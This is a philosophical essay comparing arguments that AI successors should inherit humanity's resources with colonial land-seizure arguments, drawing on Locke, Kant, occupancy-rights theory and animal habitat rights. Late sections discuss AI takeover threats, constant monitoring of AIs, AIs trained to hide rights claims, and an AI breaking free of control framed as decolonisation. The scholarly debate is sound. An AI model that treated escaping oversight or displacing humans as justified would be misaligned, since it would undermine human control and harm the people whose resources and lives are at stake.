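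This makes the gap between mice and humans different in kind from a gap between humans and some cleverer being, so the third step fails. However, newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot reason or hold anyone accountable either. Someone who draws the line at these abilities has to explain why such people are not left as unprotected as the mouse. If the explanation is that they can feel and have lives of their own, it also applies to many wild animals.

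### Beings above persons

Agar thinks a status above personhood is possible. He reasons that a stone has no moral status, a mouse has some and a person has more, and that it would be surprising if the beings who made this ranking also had the highest possible status. We may be unable to describe what would give a being a higher status, just as a mouse could not describe what gives us ours.

Agar thinks these "post-persons" might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary persons for benefits that would not justify ordinary persons in sacrificing one another. He concludes that we should not create them. His reasoning supports the fourth step of the consistency test and perhaps the fifth, but it also gives humans a reason to prevent such beings from ever existing.

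His comparison with the mouse shows only that we might be missing something. It gives us little reason to hand over any land, because anyone who wanted it could claim a superiority we can't understand. A being that really was superior should at least be able to explain why its superiority entitled it to our homes, since humans, unlike mice, can follow an argument.

### Replacing an animal and replacing a person

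The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that some animals are replaceable, meaning that it can be permissible to painlessly kill an animal with no self-awareness if we create another whose life will be at least as good. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, examines why the same should not be true of persons.

Singer answered that persons want to go on living, and that creating someone else does not make up for frustrating that desire. He compared a new desire to a debt, because satisfying the desire only cancels the debt. We do not make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. McMahan replies that if every desire were a debt, satisfying desires could never make a life better than neutral. Singer could add that happiness is good whether or not anyone desires it. But then the happiness of enough new people could outweigh one person's wish to live, and persons would be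 replaceable after all.

McMahan's own answer depends on how strong a being's interest in its future is. That interest is stronger the better the future would be and the more closely the being's present mind is connected to its future mind through memories, plans and character. A newborn baby or a simple animal has only weak connections of this kind, so its interest in continuing to live is weak, and a better life for another individual can sometimes outweigh it. A person's interest is usually far stronger.

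A large number of new and happier people could still outweigh even a strong interest, so McMahan adds moral constraints against killing those who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. He thinks these constraints are stronger for beings with greater psychological capacities. None is absolute, but he concludes that replacing a person is never permissible in practice.

Even Singer's version would justify little of what people do to wild animals. He allows only painless killing, but animals that lose their habitat often starve. He also requires a replacement whose life is at least as good, and a hen in a cage may have a much worse life than the birds that once lived where her feed is grown.

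McMahan's view gives humans some protection from higher beings. How strongly a constraint protects someone depends on that individual's own status, so humans would not lose protection just because a cleverer being appeared. But no constraint is absolute, so a large enough gain could override it. McMahan can say "never in practice" because killing one person hardly ever makes room for a vast number of happier ones. On Bostrom's figures for digital minds in space, that number could be larger than any McMahan has to consider in ordinary cases. To rely on this view, a defender of humanity would need to say that the constraint protecting persons holds even against gains of that size, or deny that lives not yet created count as gains.

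### Animals with territory of their own

Other philosophers reject the second step because they think wild animals have claims to the places where they live. In *Animal Property Rights* (2015), John Hadley proposes giving animals property rights in their territories. Human guardians would represent the animals, and a landowner who wanted to clear a forest would have to negotiate with the guardian. At Tellico, a guardian could have defended the fish's use of the river whether or not biologists considered the fish a distinct species.

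Property is an awkward way to describe what Hadley proposes. Owners can normally keep others out, but an owl and the mice it eats live in the same field, and neither can exclude the other. The proposal works best as a limit on what humans may do, with no consequences for how animals treat one another.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that wild animals form sovereign communities, so people may visit their territory but may not colonise it or govern the animals. The animals' claim is something like jurisdiction, and it does not depend on whether they improve the land. Oscar Horta objects that many wild animal populations are more like failed states, because a sovereign community should be able to meet its members' basic needs, and many wild animals produce hundreds or thousands of young, nearly all of which soon die.

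Steve Cooke's *Animal Kingdoms* (2017) defends habitat rights by appealing to wild animals' interests in where they live. This seems the most promising approach because it does not require a fish to own or govern anything. People wrong an animal that cannot live elsewhere if they destroy its home for a small benefit, much as the Fs would wrong the Gs by draining their waterhole to fill a swimming pool.

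If any of these theories is right, greater mental capacity does not by itself entitle anyone to take land. Humans could then consistently refuse to give their land to a higher being, but they would also have to stop clearing habitat for small gains. Many people who find the consistency test's conclusion outrageous would not accept that limit.

### Clearing land to prevent suffering

Horta's point about animals that die young can also support a defence of clearing habitat. If most wild animals starve or get eaten soon after birth, their lives may contain more suffering than happiness, and fewer animals would mean less suffering. Shiller takes this idea furthest. In a footnote, he describes a stronger version of his thesis, that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial creatures, and says it is about as plausible. He describes wild animals' lives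 as "desperate and uncertain" and thinks artificial creatures with the best possible lives would be an improvement, though he notes that philosophers disagree about whether we have any duty to intervene in nature.

The argument depends on facts that nobody knows. A newly hatched fish that dies within hours may feel a great deal of pain or none. Some animals that survive to adulthood may have good lives, and it is unclear how to weigh a few good lives against thousands of very short ones.

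It is also a poor defence of what people have actually done. TVA replaced the fish of a river with the fish of a lake, so the valley still had animals in it. Farmers who clear forest often fill the land with livestock, which can suffer too. To defend clearing on these grounds, someone would have to compare the suffering before and after, and people almost never clear land to reduce suffering.

A higher being could make the same argument about humans, who also grow ill, grieve and die. Most people would answer that they want to go on living and that nobody else may decide that their lives are not worth living. Animals cannot say this, but a deer runs from wolves and looks for food in the snow, which is at least some evidence against assuming that it would be better off dead.

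### Admitting that the taking was wrong

People can also accept that they have wronged wild animals by taking so much of their land. They then don't need to draw a line at personhood to deny that higher beings may take human land, because they no longer defend the practice that the consistency test relies on.

People who sincerely admitted that taking land from wild animals was wrong would not necessarily have to abandon every farm. Billions of people have no other source of food than farmland, and Waldron thinks this kind of need can supersede an old injustice. Donaldson and Kymlicka likewise take existing human settlements as a starting point and object mainly to further expansion. But need does not justify keeping pasture and feed crops that people could do without. If Poore and Nemecek are right, people could return most of the world's farmland to wild animals without anyone going hungry.

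If they admit the wrong but keep the land, a higher being might tell them that they have no right to complain when it takes their homes. Their hypocrisy would not give the being a right to the land, any more than a flaw in Roger Williams's title to his ten acres would have given Massachusetts a right to Indian land.

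## Did the colonial argument fail on its facts or on its principle?

Someone who admits that a taking was wrong still has to explain why. If colonial governments only had their facts wrong, a better-informed government could use the same argument again, whereas if they relied on a bad principle, the argument would fail even with accurate facts.

The colonists certainly had their facts wrong. Most of the land they called unused was in use, including Cherokee cornfields and grassland that Aboriginal people burned to attract game. Many colonists knew this. Ypi points out that Indians saved the English at Jamestown and Plymouth from starvation by bringing them corn and teaching them to plant it. When colonists compared yields, they counted only the goods they wanted for themselves and left out a forest's medicines and graves. The people who lost the land seldom shared in what it later produced.

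Some claims about the gains from colonization were partly true. Settlers often grew far more food, and Ypi mentions a theory that the growth of England's colonies helped it end famine. So it matters whether the argument would have succeeded if all the colonists' factual claims had been true.

### A valley where the colonists are right

Suppose 100 hunters use a valley of 1,000 acres, although they could live comfortably by hunting on 300. Four hundred newcomers, short of land at home, would get ten times as much from the other 700 acres as the hunters do, by any measure the hunters would accept. The newcomers offer them enough of the harvest for everyone to eat better than before. The hunters listen and refuse. The newcomers settle anyway, without hurting anybody, and put the whole valley under their own laws.

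No real colony was this gentle, but the case is useful because it removes the massacres and the false figures, which would be wrong on almost any view. *What's (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* describes Ypi, Stilz and others as looking for the "per se" wrong of colonialism, which is roughly what would still be wrong in this valley.

### Kant and the hunters' consent

Kleingeld argues in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Colonialism* that Immanuel Kant defended European colonialism until the early 1790s but had turned against it by 1797, when he published the work translated as *Science of Right*.

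Kant denies in §15 that people must cultivate land to acquire it. Cultivation, he says, is only a sign that someone has taken possession, and there are "many other signs that cost less trouble". In §17 he adds that a man who works someone else's land loses his labour to the owner. Kant thinks people believe otherwise because they imagine that a field can owe something to whoever worked it.

In §62 Kant allows newcomers to settle without consent only if they stay far enough from the existing inhabitants that neither group restricts the other's use of its land. Hunters and herders depend on large areas of land, so newcomers may settle among them only by contract, and the contract may not exploit their ignorance. Kant considers the reply that colonies serve the general good of the world, and answers that good purposes "cannot wash out the stain of injustice in the means". Under this rule the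 newcomers have to leave the valley, even if their harvests are good.

The best reply comes from Kant's own theory. He holds that one person's will cannot bind everyone else, so without shared laws all claims to property are provisional. People who live side by side therefore have a duty to form a state and may compel one another to do so. If the hunters have no state, it is unclear why the newcomers would be wrong to force them into one.

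Milioni compares several answers in *Nomads, Territory, and the Kantian State*. Anna Stilz argues that no international institution existed to determine which peoples already had a state, and that Europeans had no authority to decide this alone. Arthur Ripstein thinks that visitors must treat every people they meet as if it had a state. In *Kant's Nomads*, Flikschuh (2017) reads Kant as more sensitive to context than his critics allow. According to Milioni, Flikschuh thinks the duty to form a state may apply only to settled societies. Milioni argues that nomads may have had states all along, since they too could make rules, settle disputes and enforce decisions. Kant mentions "a nomadic people under a head of state".

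Milioni's answer is the most convincing one for real peoples, but it depends on what institutions they had, and colonists often claimed that hunters had no government. Even if the hunters in the valley have none, Kant's duty would only require them to set up common laws and courts with the newcomers. It would not require them to hand over 700 acres first, or to obey laws that the newcomers wrote alone.

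Kant has more trouble with his own view, in §15, that people possess as much land as they can defend. A hundred hunters can hardly guard a whole valley, so a strong enough invader could argue that they never possessed most of it. To protect the hunters, Kant needs a reason for their claim that does not depend on their strength.

### Lives built around a place

In Public Ethics Radio's *Anna Stilz on Occupancy Rights* (2013), Stilz describes a right to live permanently in an area, use it for social, cultural and economic practices, and stay there without others removing you or undermining those practices. Children and homeless people have this right even though they own no land. It protects what she calls "located life plans", the projects and relationships that depend on being in a particular place. For example, Sioux hunters needed buffalo country, an office worker needs an office and internet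 access, and the people of Taos Pueblo in New Mexico worship at a specific lake.

This explains why the newcomers' grain may not be enough. If the game leaves once ploughing starts, the grain will feed the hunters better, but they will no longer be able to hunt, teach their children to hunt or live as they had planned.

A defender of the newcomers can reply that an occupancy right is much weaker than ownership. Stilz agrees that it does not always let people keep others out or entitle them to all the income from the land. She thinks that refugees with a pressing need may expect to share a territory, and that two groups with incompatible ways of life must both make concessions. If the 400 newcomers would otherwise starve, the hunters would have to make room for them because they were in need, not because they would grow more. The newcomers would also have to adapt, perhaps by leaving gaps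 in their fences for migrating deer.

*Occupancy rights* (2020) objects that Stilz's theory mainly protects settled groups and peoples who move in predictable patterns. A people that follows irregular rain might struggle to show which land its plans depend on. Stilz could answer that such plans depend on being free to follow the rain, but this gives a few herders a claim to a very large area, and others will want to know where that claim ends.

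Guillery (2023), in *Separating the Wrong of Settlement from the Right to Exclude*, appeals to a different interest, which is people's interest in keeping the familiar customs and institutions that help them find their way through life. A large settlement can upset these even if nobody has to move. He cites Hawai'i, where settlers made up 55 percent of the population by 1890, eight years before the United States annexed the islands. The Hawaiian writer Haunani-Kay Trask says her people lost their religion, moral order and land within a century of Captain Cook's arrival. Guillery thinks settlement can be wrong in such cases if the settlers have no equally strong interest in using that particular place. But he considers the right based on this interest weak, so a defender of colonies could argue that a large enough gain outweighs it.

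### Who makes the laws

The newcomers might leave every camp and hunting trail alone and still take over the government. Margaret Moore's theory of territory, as Guillery presents it, explains why this would be wrong by combining a group's occupancy of a place with its interest in governing itself. Moore needs both parts. An interest in self-government does not by itself connect a people to one valley, since a book club can run its own affairs without controlling any land. But if the hunters already live in the valley legitimately, they need some control over it to govern their life together. The newcomers would therefore wrong them by replacing their laws, even if the new laws were better.

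A critic could fairly reply that the hunters could govern themselves just as well on 300 acres. Moore's theory does not say exactly how much territory self-government requires, and a hundred people who claimed a continent would have a poor case. The hunters may therefore have to negotiate a smaller border, but it doesn't follow that the newcomers may set the border without their agreement.

Ypi concedes far more to the newcomers than Moore does. She objects to the unequal terms of colonial rule, not to the taking of land, so she can suppose that the hunters have no territorial rights. She compares newcomers who impose a better government to parents who force their child to marry a drunk and later to leave him for someone kinder and richer. The second marriage is better, but the child again has no say in it.

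She thinks residents such as the hunters do wrong if they refuse a fair offer to form a political association with newcomers, but the newcomers may only try to persuade them. She makes an exception for people who arrive destitute and unarmed, who may provisionally use land the residents can spare but may not found a government on it.

Ypi's view is weak because equal terms might not protect the hunters. If all 500 people in the valley vote, the 400 farmers can decide to plough every acre. Ypi would want the farmers to consider the hunters' attachment to the land, but she compares such an attachment to a preference for red clothes, which a friend might consider when buying a present. According to *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018), Laura Valentini objects that Ypi leaves it unclear whether colonists deny equal terms to individuals or to a group. One vote each might give the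 hunters equal terms as individuals but leave them in a permanent minority as a people.

*Colonialism, injustices of the past, and the hole in Nine* discusses Cara Nine's related objection that Ypi leaves room for a justified settler colonialism. Nine would rule this out by giving weight to existing political associations. But many of today's states began as settler colonies, so her solution would give weight to them too. Stilz's occupancy right seems a better solution, because it would limit what the farmers could do to the hunters' way of life even after a fair vote. However, it relies on a claim to territory, which Ypi hoped to avoid in explaining the wrong of colonialism.

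### One party judging its own case

The newcomers in the valley are right that there is land to spare, but they judged that for themselves. Kent's *Commentaries on American Law* (1828) described each European nation as regulating its relations with the Indians for itself.

A biased judge can still reach the right answer. If an impartial court would also have given the newcomers 700 acres, they can say that the hunters lost nothing they were entitled to keep. This is a good reply to anyone who knows what the court would have decided, but the hunters do not know, and they have no reason to trust the people who will profit from the decision. The newcomers would not trust a rule that lets claimants judge their own case either, if a third group with better ploughs used it against them. In §60, Kant defines an unjust enemy as one who acts on a rule that would make peace impossible if everyone followed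 it, and this rule seems a clear example.

Ypi discusses a stronger reply, that if nobody acts until there is an impartial court, those who already hold the land keep it by default. This harms desperate outsiders, which is why she allows them to use spare land in the meantime. But newcomers who only want to grow more would lose some harvests by waiting, whereas the hunters may never recover the valley once farmers have cleared it. The two sides could also ask a third people to arbitrate.

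### Stealing land that was not property

Many people would call the newcomers thieves, but theft normally means taking someone's property. Indigenous activists have said both that colonists stole their land and that land is not something anyone can own, and critics accuse them of contradicting themselves. The Australian writer Keith Windschuttle asserts that Aboriginal people had no concept of property in land. The Indigenous scholar Aileen Moreton-Robinson explains that, on this view, there was no theft and no need for a treaty.

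Nichols (2020) argues in *Theft Is Property!* that colonists turned land into property and took it in a single process, which he calls "recursive dispossession". In an ordinary theft, the property exists before the thief takes it. Here the inhabitants become "original owners" only in retrospect, under a system of property the colonists brought with them. They acquire something they can use only by transferring it to someone else. Marshall's rule of 1823, under which Indians could sell their land only to the government, partly fits this description.

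Nichols explains well why people who never bought or sold land came to describe themselves as its owners. But he also needs to say what they had before the process began, or it is unclear why starting it wronged them. An occupancy right would fill this gap. Suppose villagers have always crossed a mountain by the same path, and a stranger fences it and charges a toll. He has wronged them even if they never thought of the path as anyone's property. The hunters can make the same complaint about the newcomers' fences, whether or not "theft" is the best word for what happened.

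### Rights that end when people stop using them

The other side can point out that many respectable legal systems make rights depend on use. Under adverse possession, someone who openly occupies another person's land without permission for long enough, often ten to twenty years, can become its owner. In England, a squatter on registered land can now apply for title after ten years, but the registry must notify the owner, who can usually keep the land by objecting and then evicting the squatter within two years.

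In most of the western United States, the first person to divert water from a river for a beneficial purpose, such as irrigation, gets a right to that amount ahead of everyone who comes later. In many states a user who takes none of the water for about five years can lose the right.

*In Defense — Such As It Is — of Usufructory Land Ownership* goes much further. It supports a rule, associated with the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, that people own land only while they occupy and use it. An absentee landlord would lose his farm to the tenants who work it.

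Under all of these rules, a holder's claim to a resource depends only on whether the holder has used or defended it, not on whether someone else would use it better.

| | Adverse possession | Western water law | Colonial seizure of "waste" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How holders keep the right | Evict the squatter in time, or give permission | Use the water | Farm or enclose the land |
| Who settles disputes | Courts | Courts or state officials | The colonists or their courts |
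| Can someone take the resource by using it better? | No | No, but they can buy the right | Yes |
| Does the rule apply equally to those who gain from it? | Yes | Yes | Seldom |

Modern laws on squatting and water rights can protect a worse use over a better one. A squatter can gain title to a vegetable garden and let weeds grow on it, and a farmer who wastes no water must wait behind a less efficient neighbour with an older right, or buy that right from him. These laws also let people find out in advance what they must do to keep their property, and doing it is usually easy. A landowner can stop a squatter's claim with a letter giving permission. Earl Grey's policy would have required Māori to give up living partly from forests and fisheries. The modern rules also apply to everyone, so a farmer who might lose an unused water right could gain one that somebody else abandons. Colonists did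 not apply their rule to themselves in the same way. Locke let English commoners veto an enclosure but gave American hunters no such power.

A farmer in Colorado never agreed to the state's water law either, but she can vote to change it, and the same courts protect her house and her crops. She risks losing a water right, not her country. Proudhon's supporters face a similar limit. *In Defense* accepts that no particular property rules follow logically from the principle that people own themselves. If so, a use rule is partly a convention, and one people cannot impose its convention on another just by arriving.

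Western water law generally based rights on use, a rule that tribes had no part in making. In the early 1900s, settlers in Montana were diverting the Milk River upstream of the Fort Belknap Indian reservation. If only the date of diversion had mattered, farmers with money for ditches could have taken most of the river. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the agreement creating the reservation had also reserved water for it. Courts have since held that tribes do not lose these rights by leaving the water unused.

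Kolers would let each community set its own standard for a full place, based on its "ethnogeography", or shared understanding of what land is and what it is for. The hunters could meet that standard by keeping the valley full of deer, and the newcomers could not defeat their claim by pointing to a larger harvest.

His test is fairer than Locke's, but it could still fail people when they most need protection. Between 1616 and 1619, an epidemic that probably came from Europe killed most of the people on the coast of southern New England, and the Plymouth colonists built their town on the site of an empty village. For a generation after such a disaster, the survivors may be unable to keep their land full by any standard. A fair test would have to allow time for recovery, much as a court might excuse a farmer who stopped irrigating because of a flood.

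### Verdicts on the no-title, surplus and override forms

The no-title form of the argument fails on principle. Even where colonists were right that nobody tilled the soil, people had built their lives on the land and governed themselves there. Both facts support their claim to the land even if they didn't farm it. Kant would let newcomers settle on land so remote that settling there affects nobody. The no-title form is sound in that case, but only because the land isn't being taken from anyone.

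The surplus form of the argument failed mainly on its facts, and part of its principle is right. If 400 people would otherwise starve, 100 hunters who can live well on 300 acres ought to let them use some of the rest. On this point Ypi and Stilz are more persuasive than Kant, who would require a contract even then. Vattel went wrong by basing the hunters' share on what they would need if they became farmers, letting the newcomers calculate it, and letting them govern the land as well as farm it. Without these mistakes, his principle would help refugees but give nothing to people who could live at home and merely wanted to farm more land.

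The override form is harder to judge because governments use eminent domain routinely. But someone who loses a field to a new road usually belongs to the public that will use the road, can vote against the officials who planned it, and can ask a court to review the price. Colonised peoples seldom had any of these protections. A very large gain might still justify taking a small piece of another people's land, for example to build a flood barrier that would save thousands of lives, provided that the builders paid for the land and an impartial body heard the objections. Colonial governments rarely met even those conditions.

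Payment cannot justify taking a whole homeland and its government. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty, but it took them back after prospectors found gold. Nichols recounts that an act of 1877 made the Sioux give up the hills in exchange for rations to relieve their starvation. In 1980 the government admitted that it had seized the land illegally and offered $120 million. The Lakota, one of the Sioux peoples, refused the money and still demand the land. Their refusal is strong evidence that the money would not make up for what they lost, because they are among the poorest communities in the country and have had more than forty years to change their minds.

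## How far the argument for AI successors repeats the colonial one

Shiller's argument differs from the colonial ones because it would let humanity refuse to give up anything. The Lakota, by contrast, could refuse the money for the Black Hills but could not keep the land. The table compares the nine cases on this and other points. Its entry for AI successors describes Shiller's proposal, which is more definite than Faggella's.

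| Case | Holder | Claimant | Measure of value | Who judges | Consent | Compensation | What happens to the holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locke's America | Native hunters | English settlers | Yield per acre, English prices | The settler | Not needed | None | Keep fields, lose hunting grounds |
| Cherokee removal | Cherokee Nation | Georgia and the United States | Farming | American officials | Council refused, about twenty people signed | Up to $5 million | Forced west, thousands died |
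| Australia | Aboriginal peoples and Torres Strait Islanders | The Crown | Farming, "settled law" | Colonial courts | Not sought | Usually none | Lost most land, recovered some after 1992 |
| Māori land | Māori tribes | The Crown | Cultivation | Crown officials and courts | Sales, often unfair | About a tenth of a penny an acre in the South Island | Ngāi Tahu kept about a thousandth |
| Detroit and New London | Homeowners | Cities, for developers | Jobs and taxes | City officials, then courts | Not needed | Market value | Had to move |
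| AI successors | Humanity | Artificial creatures | Well-being | Humans | Needed | None | Die out gradually |
| Distant galaxies | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | Humans or AIs | Good lives | Nobody yet | Nobody to ask | None | No known holders |
| Digital minds in need | Humans | Digital minds | Survival or welfare | Unsettled | Disputed | None | Share, keep a minimum or starve |
| Tellico Dam | Farmers and fish | TVA | Power and development | Congress | Not needed | Payment for farms, nothing for fish | Farmers moved, fish lost the river |

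In the colonial cases, the claimants or their own courts decided whether the holders were using the land properly. Shiller leaves that decision to the holders, so on this point his proposal is the furthest from the colonial pattern, but it is also the only one in the table intended to leave no holders.

### Who has made the comparison

Few writers have compared AI with colonists in any detail. Lobo, a lawyer and ethicist, comes closest in *The Silicon Conquistadors*. He pictures AI as a fleet nearing our shores, and thinks humans are as vulnerable as the Aztecs or Māori were just before they met Europeans. His comparison is about power, because he fears that AI might rule us whether or not it would use anything better than we do. He also doubts that kindness would make AI safe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, has suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct, and Lobo replies that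 boarding schools in Canada and Australia harmed Indigenous children in the name of educating them.

Other writers mostly compare colonists with AI companies. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) reports that a growing number of scholars think AI's impact repeats colonial patterns of extraction and exploitation. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security) that talk of a frontier once gave Americans a "permission structure" for imperialism, and could now excuse AI companies that take data or underpay workers. Irwin and White's *Decolonising Technological Futures* discusses Māori experience of colonialism alongside the physicist Max Tegmark's account of AI.

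The point about companies matters for successors too. If people came to believe that artificial successors deserve humanity's resources, the companies that want land and electricity to build them would benefit first, because creatures that don't exist can't collect anything. But these writers are mainly concerned with power and exploitation, so the parallels and differences below come from comparing the nine cases directly.

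### Whose scale, and whose loss

Locke valued land by its yield per acre and by what its produce would sell for in England, and both measures favoured people who farmed intensively. Shiller's premise about finite resources has the same form, because it ranks users by how much well-being they get from a given amount of land and energy. Few people have ever tried to live efficiently in this sense, and a widow who heats a large house for herself and her dog would rank very low.

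Still, well-being is a fairer measure of good use than the value of a grain harvest. Hunters in America had no reason to care about the price of wheat in England, but nearly everyone cares whether lives go well. Shiller could therefore explain his measure to the people who now hold the resources and expect many of them to accept at least part of it. Faggella would find this harder because he appeals to kinds of value that humans cannot imagine and so cannot check.

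Both arguments also start by describing the current holders unflatteringly. Locke described Native Americans as needy, and later colonists often attacked their subjects' intelligence. They held that non-white peoples were less intelligent and so "unqualified to rule over themselves and their lands", as the philosopher Stephen Cave summarises it in *Intelligence*, an essay reposted by St. Cloud State University. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave 2020) suggests that this habit of equating intelligence with dominance now feeds fears of superintelligence. People who assume that the most intelligent should rule have good reason to fear something more intelligent than themselves.

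Faggella's claim that a successor would rank far above us fits this pattern closely. Shiller's argument doesn't, because it doesn't require successors to be cleverer than us. He also knows human failings at first hand, whereas Locke wrote about America without ever visiting it. But Shiller compares humans as they are with artificial creatures as designers might one day make them. Jackson's comparison of Indian forests with American cities was similarly lopsided, although the cities he described already existed.

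The two arguments are most alike in how they treat the holders' loss. Jackson likened the removal of the Cherokee to a settler's move west. Shiller suggests that the last humans need not be lonely, and his principle applies only if their loss is fairly small.

One way to test such an estimate is to ask the people who would bear the loss. The Cherokee National Council's unanimous refusal to sell is good evidence that the land was worth more to the Cherokees than the price offered. If most people with a free choice kept having children, that would likewise suggest that Shiller underestimates what they would be giving up. He could reply that they are biased towards their own species, but if he explained every refusal this way, none could count against his estimate.

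### Successors that nobody has built

The case for AI successors is weaker than the colonial case in one respect, because its supporters cannot appeal to need, which was the soundest part of the surplus form. Vattel's newcomers were real people, and some of them may have been short of land. Digital minds remain "largely hypothetical", as Shiller himself wrote in January 2026, and nobody goes hungry if humanity refuses to make way for them.

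Another difference from the colonial case is that humans would make the successors. Designers could create AIs that need very little and respect other people's property, whereas hunters had no say in what settlers wanted or how many came. A supporter might add that leaving resources to one's own creations is inheritance rather than conquest.

The trouble with this reply is that a few companies would build the successors, while more than eight billion people have a stake in the resources. The few Cherokees who signed the treaty at New Echota had no authority to act for their nation. An AI company that handed over control of the future would have no more authority than they did, and it would be acting for far more people.

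Lobo also worries that some people might side with AI against the rest of humanity. His examples are Urban and La Malinche. Urban, a Hungarian engineer, offered a cannon to the emperor in Constantinople, was turned down, and built one for the Ottomans, who used it to take the city. La Malinche, an Indigenous woman, helped Hernán Cortés against the Aztecs. She is a poor example of betrayal, because she came to the Spaniards as a slave and owed the Aztecs nothing. But her case suggests that people whom the present order treats badly may have little reason to defend it against newcomers.

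### A superiority that might be real

The colonists were wrong about the minds of the people they dispossessed, but supporters of AI successors might be right about AI. Scientific American's *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that building our successors might be humanity's greatest achievement. It also warns that "illusory superiority" is deeply rooted in human nature. That warning applies both to people who assume nothing could surpass them and to people who claim to speak for something superior.

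University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* argues that machines with superhuman intelligence should also be ethically superhuman, because otherwise they would amplify our faults. Shiller's argument works only if the successors' own lives go better than ours, and neither superhuman intelligence nor superhuman ethics guarantees that.

Ethical superiority might even count against taking land and resources, because a being that understood ethics better than we do would presumably understand why people object to losing their homes.

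This difference from the colonial cases is also smaller than it seems, because some of the colonists' advantages were real. Farmers usually got more food from an acre than hunters. In the imagined valley where the newcomers were correct about everything, they still had no right to settle without the hunters' agreement. If AI is superior, the argument for AI successors has a stronger factual basis than the colonial one, but it still needs a premise about rights.

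### Asking people to give things up

Shiller's refusal to use force is the most important difference. But colonial governments often claimed to seek consent too. In 1829 Jackson told Congress that Indian emigration "should be voluntary", but in the same message he said the Cherokees must emigrate or obey state law. People who had lost their jobs to AI and relied on its owners for an income might feel similar pressure if those owners asked them to give up their votes.

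Lobo points out that humans today, unlike the peoples Spain was conquering in the Americas, have the power for now to stop what is coming, and bases a proposal on this difference. Around 1550 the king of Spain ordered a pause in the conquest while scholars debated at Valladolid whether it was just. Lobo wants a "Valladolid Debate 2.0" about AI.

The original debate is a discouraging precedent. The judges never agreed on a verdict, no Indigenous person argued the case, and the conquests went on. A debate about AI would at least let the people with something to lose take part. It would also have to include people from outside the countries and companies that build AI, or most of those with something to lose would again be absent.

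The power to refuse can also disappear quickly. Earl Grey backed down in 1847 partly because there were so many Māori, but by about 1858 settlers outnumbered them. In the 1860s the colonial government confiscated roughly three million acres of Māori land. A promise that humans may always keep what they have would do little to protect them if they later lost the means to enforce it.

### When humans are the masters

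The comparison also works with AIs as the exploited party. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI who is like a normal human in essential respects. Her makers constantly monitor her behaviour and thoughts, usually without her knowledge. Companies will sell or rent AIs like her, and nobody will pay her for her work. The paper concludes that she is plausibly a victim of exploitation.

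Emma's makers could design her to accept all this. The paper argues that her consent to monitoring would be objectionable if it ultimately rested on deception and brainwashing. The same standard should apply to humans, whose consent to giving up their resources would be just as objectionable if persuasive AIs had manipulated them into it.

Lobo notes that an AI that tried to break free might regard its struggle as decolonisation. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer helps readers imagine the AI's side by describing humans whose purpose is to serve ants. In one version, the humans spread through the galaxy and use other planets to defend anthills on Earth. Conitzer thinks it is reasonable to worry about a universe devoted to protecting a single species. But he takes no position on whether a superintelligent AI should be free, and he grants that AI differs from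 the humans in his story because we create it.

Even Locke leaves it unclear whether making a mind gives the maker a right to own it. He held that humans belong to God because God made them (§6). But in his *First Treatise* he denied that fathers own their children, and challenged any father who thought himself the maker to list the parts of his child's body and explain what they do. AI engineers might fail this test too. Lobo quotes Judd Rosenblatt, who runs an AI company, as saying that even the top engineers "have no idea how AI actually works".

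If a digital mind owned itself, Locke's theory would also give it a claim to the products of its labour, whether or not it used resources better than humans. If AIs did most of the world's work, humans could owe them a very large debt. But humans would owe it only to the AIs that had done the work, not to a more efficient AI that had done none.

AIs might never ask for what they are owed. *Futures with Digital Minds* lists several possible reasons, including that companies may train them not to claim rights or experiences. Their silence would therefore be weak evidence that they had no complaint. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that digital people would have no legal rights by default, and says there is a case for letting them sue humans who harm them. It adds that such rights might reduce the risk of a takeover by giving AIs peaceful ways to get what they want.

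Humans could exploit AIs and also be wronged by them. Some Cherokee farmers held slaves when Georgia took their land. Their slaveholding was wrong despite the theft, but it gave Georgia no right to their farms. Likewise, humans who exploited AIs would owe them freedom and back pay but would keep their own claim to a home.

### What a bad record can prove

In colonial history, people who stood to gain from taking land repeatedly decided that they would use it much better than its holders and that the holders would lose little. That history is evidence about how far to trust people who make this kind of claim. It cannot refute the case for AI successors, because an argument can be sound even if terrible people have used it.

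Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much this should matter. Suppose you give a 20 percent chance (an invented figure) to the claim that AI successors would use humanity's resources much better and that humans would lose comparatively little. Then you learn that someone who has studied the claim endorses it.

Suppose the claim has a 20 percent probability of being true before someone endorses it. If she is a careful and impartial judge, she might endorse it 90 percent of the time if it is true and 10 percent of the time if it is false. Her endorsement then raises the probability to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69 percent. But if she is like the colonial claimants, she might endorse the claim 80 percent of the time even when it is false. Her endorsement then raises the probability only to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.64), or about 22 percent.

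It has not lowered the probability, though, which would happen only if people like her endorsed such claims more often when they were false than when they were true. A bad record can make a claimant's word almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. It also doesn't affect evidence that is independent of the claimant's word. If scientists found a reliable way to tell whether an artificial mind was happy, the results would count in full no matter who had hoped for them.

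*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that successionist ideas spread partly because they are comforting. If so, their popularity among AI developers is weak evidence that they are true.

### Which record to use

Choosing a comparison group for the supporters of AI successors is the hard part. The same calculation, again with invented error rates, gives very different answers for three groups.

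| The supporter resembles | Chance of endorsing a false claim | Probability after the endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| A promoter of colonies | 80% | 22% |
| A city official planning a development | 50% | 31% |
| A campaigner for outsiders, at a cost to herself | 20% | 53% |

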